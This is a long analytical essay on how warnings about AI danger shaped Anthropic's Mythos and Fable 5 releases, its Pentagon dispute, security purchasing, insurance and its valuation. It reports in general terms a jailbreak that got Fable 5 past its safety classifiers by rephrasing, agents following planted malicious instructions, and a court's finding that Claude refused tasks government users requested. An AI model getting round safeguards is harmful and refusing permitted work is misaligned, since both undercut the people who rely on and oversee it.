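Altman's comparison is partly wrong. Anthropic did not put the flaws into OpenBSD or Firefox, and it was giving away $100 million in credits, not charging that amount. If similar models were coming anyway, the partners needed protection whether or not Anthropic built its own model. Altman had a stronger point about the choice of customers. Anthropic decided which companies could search their software for flaws with the best available tool, and any of those companies' competitors left off the list had to use weaker tools.

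But OpenAI does much the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Altman's charge of hoarding power therefore applies to both companies, unless choosing the customers for a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, in which case he was criticising a rival for taking it. Neither his interest in the matter nor Anthropic's settles which view is right.

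### Nine weeks later

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public under the name Claude Fable 5. The release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it was more confident in the safeguards.

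The safeguards use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass these requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes stop harmless work. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. For either version, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens a customer fed in and $50 for every million the model produced, which was 40% of what Mythos Preview cost.

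Much depends on how hard the classifiers are to trick, or "jailbreak". Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so for rewards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. AISI made progress towards one despite having only a short time to test. Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them take enough time and resources that its staff could catch them.

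The timing looks awkward because Anthropic had written in its 22 May update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it considered its own robust enough for a general release. It had been working on them for months, so they may have been nearly ready in May. But the company judging whether they were ready also had a product to launch.

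Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Its public reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was calm. Anthropic said it understood that the government had seen a jailbreak. It described the flaws found with it as minor and already known, and argued that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find them too. It wrote that Fable, with its safeguards, posed risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

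The April warning and the June reassurance are consistent, because the warning concerned the model without safeguards and the reassurance concerned a narrow way around them. But the emphasis changed as soon as alarm threatened to stop sales. Anthropic brought the models back online on 30 June, after promising to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

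### Was the danger oversold?

The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the June release exposed a routine of "scare, hype, release". He observed that the world had not ended and that a model once considered too dangerous to release was now available to anyone "for the right price". He saw the same routine in 2019, when some of the same people announced GPT-2 at OpenAI.

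Marcus's account leaves out that the released product differed from the withheld one, a distinction Bloomberg made in its headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has restricted the withheld version since then. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, and it offers the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to vetted defenders and life scientists. A company running a simple "scare, hype, release" routine would have had little reason to keep turning customers away from the restricted version.

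Anthropic's defenders can reply that the delay gave people time to repair software and build safeguards. The evidence on repairs is mixed. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. In open-source software, however, Anthropic knew of only 75 patches for the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported by 22 May. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Fable 5 arrived almost four weeks before that period ended for flaws reported at the April launch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

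A patch also protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. According to Axios, Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. The nine-week delay therefore helped large companies that could repair their own code but did much less for everyone who depends on volunteers, so the defence of the delay has to rest mainly on the safeguards.

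A shortage of computing capacity may explain part of the delay. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 off its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. If capacity was short in June, it may also have been short in April, when selling to a small group of customers at a high price would have suited the company regardless of its views about hackers. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for restricting Mythos, and a shortage would not explain why the version without safeguards is still restricted.

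Anthropic's internal test results could show which of these readings is right. If the classifiers failed often in April and rarely in June, the delay served its stated purpose. If they performed about as well in both months, the stock market filing and the supply of computing power become more likely explanations for the date. AISI plans to build networks with active defenders, and outside tests of the unrestricted model against them would show whether the original danger was as great as Anthropic implied. Any release by rivals of equally capable models with weaker safeguards should lead to more attacks if Anthropic was right, and to little change if Marcus was.

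### The record of attacks

Early figures support the sceptics, though less strongly than they seem to. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%) by the end of June, about the same share as for flaws in general. They had used only one of 126 published flaws from Glasswing, which was in the web publishing software Ghost. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far, and that the effect was real but modest.

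These numbers mostly cover flaws that defenders found first. They provide little evidence about attackers who use AI to find their own flaws, because those attackers have no reason to credit the tool. Anthropic also withheld Mythos from the public for most of the period, so one would expect a quiet spring whether the restriction worked or there was never much to fear. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, looked directly at attacks and found that in the same six months AI mostly helped criminals with methods they already used, rather than running operations alone.

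By November, Fortune was carrying headlines about a "vulnpocalypse" after four major US systems broke in six days, and about bank accounts and airline tickets under attack from "rogue AI". After such headlines, Marcus's remark in June that the world had not ended looks premature. The reported incidents would support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos only if investigators found that attackers had used abilities like the ones it withheld. If the attackers had tricked a public model, the incidents would count against its developer's safeguards. If they had exploited an old flaw that nobody had patched, the incidents would reflect slow repairs more than AI.

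## How danger claims affect what governments and companies buy

A company or government department buying a security tool has to decide that it needs one, find the money, choose a supplier and agree on a contract. It often also insures itself against whatever the tool fails to stop. Claims about danger can affect each of these decisions, and they do not always help the company that makes them. In April 2026, banks and government agencies were asking for Anthropic's Mythos model because of the company's warnings about it, while the Pentagon was shutting Anthropic out because it had called two military uses of Claude unsafe.

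### What a frightened buyer should pay

Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $50 million, and its managers put the chance of one at 2% a year. A tool that cuts this chance by 30% is worth $300,000 a year to them (50 million × 0.02 × 0.3). Then they read that AI can break into every major operating system, and they raise their estimate to 10%. The same tool is now worth $1.5 million a year to them.

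The higher estimate may be correct, because attacks become more likely when more people can carry them out, and Mythos could write a working exploit overnight for engineers with no security training. But the estimate is right for this company only if attackers have such a model, or soon will, and the company's systems contain flaws that the model could find. As long as only vetted defenders can use the model, its abilities are mainly a reason to expect more attacks later.

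If the tool costs $800,000 a year, the managers only need to know whether the yearly chance of an attack exceeds about 5.3%, the point above which the tool pays for itself. Buying it when the true chance is 2% wastes $500,000 a year, and going without it when the true chance is 10% costs $700,000 a year. The company's own history will not help much, because a company facing a 10% risk still has a 59% chance of getting through five years without an attack. A hundred similar companies that pooled their records would learn faster, since they should see about ten attacks a year if the chance is 10% and about two if it is 2%.

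Warnings can also be about attacks that the tool cannot stop. If the risk rises to 10% because of new kinds of attack, and the tool prevents only 5% of those, it is worth $500,000 a year instead of $1.5 million, which is less than its $800,000 price. A buyer can't judge how well a product works against attackers from a vivid account of what they can do. Such an account also raises the value of cheaper defences, such as installing patches sooner.

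Budgeting adds another bias, because a security manager who would lose her job after a breach, but not after overpaying for software, has good reason to prefer the higher estimate of the risk and to cite the headlines when she asks for funding.

### Threat inflation before AI

Critics accused the security industry of exploiting danger claims long before Mythos. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2012), first circulated in 2011, compared warnings of cyber doomsday with the portrayal of Iraq before the 2003 invasion and with the "bomber gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. The paper called for a better justification for the government's growing spending. In a summary on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2011), Brito wrote that there was very little verifiable evidence for the threats and that Congress and the press had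 barely questioned them. He described an emerging "cyber-industrial complex" that might create demand for security as well as supply it.

Other researchers were making similar complaints. Sean Lawson's paper *Beyond Cyber Doom*, cited in a 2012 post on Technology Liberation Front, documented the growing use of fear and doomsday scenarios in cybersecurity debates.

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed that the subject deserved debate but argued that Brito and Watkins had reached the wrong conclusions. Their argument does have a gap, since a threat can be large even when public evidence of it is thin. Companies hide breaches and governments classify what they know, and this secrecy also makes exaggeration easy. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion,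 a serious loss but far short of doomsday.

Buyers of Mythos could check some of the seller's claims themselves, unlike the members of Congress whom Brito and Watkins had in mind. A bank with access could run the model on its own software and count the real flaws it found. This would not measure how likely an attack was, but the bank would depend less on the seller's account. Organisations without access still had to rely on what others told them.

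### Banks and agencies turn to Mythos

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Canada's central bank held a similar meeting that Friday.

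Officials also encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it within a week. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, told analysts that the bank was "supplementing" its cyber defences, and Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) linked his remarks to the regulators' warning.

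The officials cited no specific threat to banks, according to Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a financial institution, though in one, a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before announcing it, so some of what regulators told the banks may have come from Anthropic's own description.

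A recommendation from a customer's regulator is extremely valuable to a seller, because a bank that ignored the advice and then suffered a breach would have to explain itself to the Federal Reserve's examiners. Officials could have warned the banks about AI-assisted attacks without naming a tool. By naming Mythos, they also influenced the choice of vendor. They may have had no equally good tool to recommend, since the UK's AI Security Institute found the next best model well behind Mythos that month. Still, they had privately briefed a handful of large banks about one company's product, and Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* uses the meeting as its case in setting out how officials should run such briefings.

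In February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but a court later put the order on hold. On 17 April, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent met Dario Amodei. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the Treasury was among the agencies interested in getting Mythos.

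A day earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had quoted an official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said the company was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". The same official thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every leading model. The warning had therefore worked even on someone who distrusted the company's motives, probably because ignoring it seemed riskier than checking it.

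Government interest in Mythos did not necessarily lead to sales. The White House budget office told Nextgov that it was examining the model but had not yet given anyone access (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). By 29 April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and adopt Mythos, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). News reports that Anthropic later submitted in court said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. Anthropic was also committing resources to protecting critical software at no cost to its national security customers, so at first it gained mostly goodwill and a way back into government.

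### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in its terms for the Pentagon.

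Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not address. The warning about weapons is hard to read as an advertisement, since the danger it describes comes from the product not being good enough.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might endanger national security by sabotaging or tampering with government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would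 treat the company as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them six months to stop. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March, making Anthropic the first American company to be publicly designated in this way, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

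Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product's design or operation |
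| Pentagon's reason, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. She also noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government's interest in Mythos also looked inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory, but the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael said a week later that the company was still a designated risk. The other designation remained in force.

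In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas focused on how Anthropic trains its models. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". This is consistent with Lin's finding, because a developer that cannot alter a deployed model still decides how the next one will behave. But Lin had examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model.

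A military buyer is entitled to reject a weapon component that might refuse to work and to buy from someone else, as Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. But the designation also restricted what the Pentagon's contractors could use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, on the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could be a supply-chain risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that contractors would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

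On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, and a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview and cites CNBC's report that the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed.

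### Customers lost and gained

Because of the dispute, Anthropic also lost business outside the Pentagon. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers.

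Contractors also have trouble working out what the ban covers. It applies to work on a federal contract, which could include using an accounting program with Claude built in. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove all Anthropic products to be safe, which would lose Anthropic sales unrelated to weapons.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the February figure. The appeals court in Washington cited Anthropic's valuation of more than $900 billion as a reason to doubt that the designation had badly damaged the company's reputation.

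This does not show that the refusal won customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on selling to businesses, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. Better evidence would be customers who named the refusal as a reason for buying, or unusually fast growth among those most worried about surveillance. The losses are easier to trace because the customers who left could cite a government order.

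OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can set safety limits and still win a Pentagon contract. It announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, though Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, then Anthropic was probably excluded more for its public criticism of the Pentagon than for its limits, as Judge Lin concluded. If OpenAI's contracts let the military decide what counts as surveillance, the Pentagon gave up much less than it would have under Anthropic's terms.

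### When the danger is a rival's product

Judge Henderson thought Congress had written the supply-chain law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Buyers have treated Chinese AI models as such a threat since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Texas barred it from state employees' devices that month. In March, OpenAI described DeepSeek to the White House as state-controlled and urged the government to consider restrictions on Chinese models. Such restrictions would benefit OpenAI by removing a cheap competitor, whether or not they made anyone safer.

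Some of the concerns can be tested. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre also promotes American AI, but other laboratories can repeat the test because anyone can download the model.

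Purchasing rules work better when they specify the risk they are meant to prevent. DeepSeek's own app sends customers' data to servers in China, but an organisation can avoid this by running the downloaded model on its own computers. A rule about where data goes would exclude the app and permit the download. Both are vulnerable to planted instructions, so a rule that required models to pass a test for that weakness could exclude both, along with any American model that failed.

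American companies can raise alarms about each other too. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, the government directive that took Fable 5 offline in June followed Amazon researchers' discovery that rephrasing a question could get the model to reveal software vulnerabilities. The researchers took this to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells competing models. Some analysts thought Amazon was genuinely worried, while others suspected that it welcomed a setback for a competitor. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

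The directive also gave foreign buyers a security reason to avoid American AI, because they had just seen Washington switch off a product without warning. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually turn to domestic suppliers, though he thought Europe had no real competitor to the American models.

### Who pays after a catastrophe

Insurance changes how much a buyer should spend on protection. If a policy would cover $40 million of the $50 million loss in the earlier example, the company stands to lose only $10 million, and at a 2% risk the tool is worth $60,000 a year. If the insurer then excludes attacks that use AI, and all the likely attacks use it, the tool is worth $300,000 a year again. The exclusion multiplies the tool's value by five, as the alarm did, without anyone changing their estimate of the danger.

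Insurers have their own reason to fear a catastrophe, because many customers could file claims at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 such companies in full expects about 20 attacks a year at $50 million each, and can fund the $1 billion in claims by charging each company a little over $1 million. This works as long as the attacks are mostly independent. If attackers use a single flaw in a widely used AI model to hit 200 customers in a week, the insurer owes $10 billion. Insurers can limit such losses by capping what they pay or by excluding the cause from coverage, as they have long done with war and nuclear accidents.

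In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers give up premiums when they refuse coverage, so their caution deserves more weight than a warning that costs nothing. But they may refuse because they have too little data to set a price, rather than because they think a disaster is likely.

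Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that customers might respond to its dispute with the Pentagon by delaying purchases or demanding extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. One such protection is a promise that the developer will pay for any harm its model causes. If the developer doesn't have enough insurance, customers can recover only from what it has left after other claims.

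## How danger claims enter the price of an AI company

Investors in Anthropic are paying mostly for profits the company might make in the late 2030s and beyond, while customers pay for what Claude can do now. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated what Anthropic would have to earn to justify the $965 billion valuation it reached in May. In that calculation, about three quarters of the value came from cash that would arrive more than ten years later.

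The revenue Anthropic needs to justify its valuation depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors want a 15% yearly return and the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as cash, it needs about $1.47 trillion of revenue in year ten. If investors accept 10% and the company keeps 40%, it needs $386 billion. Nobody can check forecasts that far ahead, so warnings of catastrophe could affect the price considerably.

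### A price as an average over futures

An investor who is unsure how things will turn out can list the possible futures, estimate what the company would be worth in each, and weight each estimate by its probability. Suppose there are only two. In an ordinary future, AI is a useful kind of business software and the company is worth $200 billion. In a transformed one, AI does much of the world's work and the company is worth $5 trillion. An investor who gives the transformed future a 5% chance should value the company at $440 billion:

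0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 440

Then she reads a warning that AI could soon overpower governments, and she raises that chance to 15%. The company has sold nothing more, but she now values it at $920 billion:

0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 5,000 = 920

She should also allow for the catastrophe itself. If a tenth of the transformed futures end in disaster and pay shareholders nothing, the value is still $845 billion:

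0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 845

Disaster would have to claim 64% of the transformed futures before the value fell back to $440 billion.

The warning raised the price only because it changed her mind about how powerful AI would become. Suppose another investor already gave transformation a 15% chance, and the warning only raises his estimate of the risk that it ends in disaster from 10% to 20%. His valuation falls from $845 billion to $770 billion. Danger claims should therefore raise a company's valuation most while investors doubt that AI will be transformative, and begin to lower it once they believe it will be.

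### What shareholders pay for and what they don't

The example counts a catastrophe only as a loss of the company's value. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if a $1 trillion company caused $20 trillion of damage, they would bear at most a twentieth of it. The rest would fall on people who may never have bought a share or used the product. A company's share price can therefore be high even when the expected harm of its work to everyone else exceeds the expected benefit.

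Shareholders do bear the cost of the regulation, lawsuits and lost customers that a warning can bring. Suppose the warning that raised the company's value to $845 billion also leads to rules that halve its worth in the transformed future, while lawsuits and lost customers reduce its worth in the ordinary future from $200 billion to $120 billion. Its value then falls to about $440 billion, where it started. With only the rules, or only the lawsuits and lost customers, it would still be worth more than at the start. Anthropic faced a small version of these costs in June, when a government order took Fable 5 off the market for over two weeks.

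The writer Brian Phillips, in a passage reproduced on the blog ayjay (2026), argues that the power to destroy humanity is the kind of pitch that brings in a trillion dollars. He adds that if the world ends, "an investor's losses won't matter anyway." He is partly right, since extinction would wipe out every investment, so fear of it is no reason to prefer shares in a supermarket to shares in an AI company. But someone who thinks the world may end soon has less reason to invest in anything, because she could spend the money now.

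*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models both effects for publicly traded shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, and Chen's preface points out some of the paper's errors. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household a quarter poorer. AI companies' dividends jump when this happens, so households buy AI shares as a kind of insurance against being displaced, which pushes up the price.

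| Yearly chance of a singularity | Singularities that end in extinction | AI shares: price ÷ yearly dividend | Other shares: price ÷ yearly dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Raising the chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1% increases the price of AI shares by far more than a 20% extinction risk lowers it. The risk of extinction lowers the price of all shares, but it lowers AI shares more because extinction could occur in some of the futures where they would otherwise pay the most.

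The insurance motive fits warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. A worker who believed Dario Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs would have a reason to own shares in the company whose AI replaced her. The premium also depends on the public being unable to buy stakes in private AI companies, so by Chen's reasoning Anthropic's listing should have reduced it a little. The model shows how danger could affect a price, but evidence that it did has to come from what investors paid.

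### Anthropic's price and its revenue

Critics have pointed to two occasions when Anthropic's valuation rose soon after a warning. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the company raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Marcus observed that its valuation "leapt up" after it called Mythos too dangerous to release.

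The second rise was fast. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported the February funding round. On 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that investors were offering to invest at more than twice that valuation, and that Anthropic had so far turned them down.

But revenue was rising about as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026) put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and $30 billion in early April. Dividing each valuation by run-rate revenue at the time gives the price investors put on each dollar of sales.

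| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | At most 37 |
| 12 February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| 15 April 2026 (offers) | About $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| 28 May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | At most 21 |
| 18 November 2026 (listing price) | About $1.5 trillion | About $81 billion | 18 |

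At February's ratio of valuation to revenue, revenue of $30 billion would have justified a valuation of about $814 billion, slightly more than the reported offers. Revenue growth can therefore explain the April jump without a danger premium. Mythos could not have produced most of that revenue growth, which came before Anthropic announced it. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) calculates that run-rate revenue grew by 58% in March alone. The January essay seems even less likely to have raised the price, because investors paid less per dollar of revenue in February than in September.

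This doesn't rule out a Mythos effect. The ratio fell in all the other intervals in the table, as one might expect of a growing company, and it might have fallen in April too without Mythos. Investors may also have decided on their offers before the announcement, since the date of a newspaper report doesn't show when negotiations took place. And Anthropic refused the offers, so $800 billion may have been less than the company could have got.

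The Next Web called the decision to withhold Mythos a "credibility marker" for investors comparing Anthropic with its rivals, whether or not the claim was justified. The decision could also have helped indirectly. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working with large companies on defence "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world." If those officers then bought more of Anthropic's ordinary models, its revenue would rise, but the ratio would not show the benefit.

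Valuation and revenue figures for AI companies are rough. Peterson warns that investors in private rounds often get preferred shares with special protections, so applying their price to every share can overstate what the company is worth. Run-rate revenue is unaudited, and developers differ in how they count sales made through cloud companies.

At least one professional valuation from this period had no separate entry for danger. In *Anthropic*, a June note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) valued the company at $180 billion to $290 billion if its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the models) was below 35%, and at up to $1.65 trillion if the margin was 55% or more and growth was faster. Rolfes calculated that the May price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, about seven to nine times the level Anthropic expected by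 the end of June. Belief in a transformed future could still affect that calculation by making so much growth in four years seem possible.

### The September slowdown call

On 12 September, with the listing approaching, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their best models more slowly. A promise of slower progress should affect a valuation differently from a claim that AI is powerful, because it delays profits. For an investor who wants a 15% annual return, a one-year delay makes those profits worth 13% less today.

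AI-related shares around the world fell the following Monday. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, attributed this to fears that a slowdown would hurt companies across the industry. Makers of chips and data centres would be among those with the most to lose, because their sales depend on developers building ever larger models.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily treat the calls as bad news. He said they would have to worry only if the companies announced that "we're not going to IPO, we're not going to use any more compute". In effect, he was treating the calls as statements that didn't commit the companies to anything. Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity in the 11 months to August and was in preliminary talks about a listing at around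 $2 trillion, which suggests that it expected to keep growing.

Investors' estimates in early October support Luria. The Paypers (2026) reports that three weeks after the essay, prospective buyers still thought a fair valuation might be as high as $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion because of a company briefing on its finances later that month. When the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, investors began discussing valuations between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion.

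Anthropic's third-quarter accounts may explain why investors were worried. *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that computing costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profitable second quarter. Anthropic had also committed to about $900 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. Investors could see this as a cost problem without having any view on whether AI might kill people.

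### The listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, with trading to begin the next day, and offered 980 million of them. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares that could be issued later, such as those promised to staff. Counting only shares already issued, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion. Comparing this lower figure with the May valuation by mistake could make a 55% gain look like one of about 12%.

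The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%. The National reports that PitchBook had valued them at $79 each, and that investors had ordered about six times as many as were available. On the same day, according to The Irish Times, Amodei said the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The promise did not deter buyers, though most had placed their orders before he made it.

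The price then fell as low as $73.85 within seven trading days, before closing at a record $126 on 4 December. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) linked the recovery to the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose brief absence had hurt AI shares generally. Within about two weeks, the company's valuation ranged from 16 to 28 times sales, based on October's revenue. That range is wider than the whole change between February and the listing, so any effect of danger claims would have to be very large to be visible.

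### OpenAI's price

OpenAI's leaders have warned about many of the same dangers as Anthropic's. In March investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, roughly 36 times its annualised revenue of about $24 billion. Anthropic was valued at 27 times revenue both before and after the Mythos announcement. If withholding a frightening model earned a premium, one would expect Anthropic's multiple to be higher than OpenAI's, although the gap is uncertain because the two companies count revenue differently.

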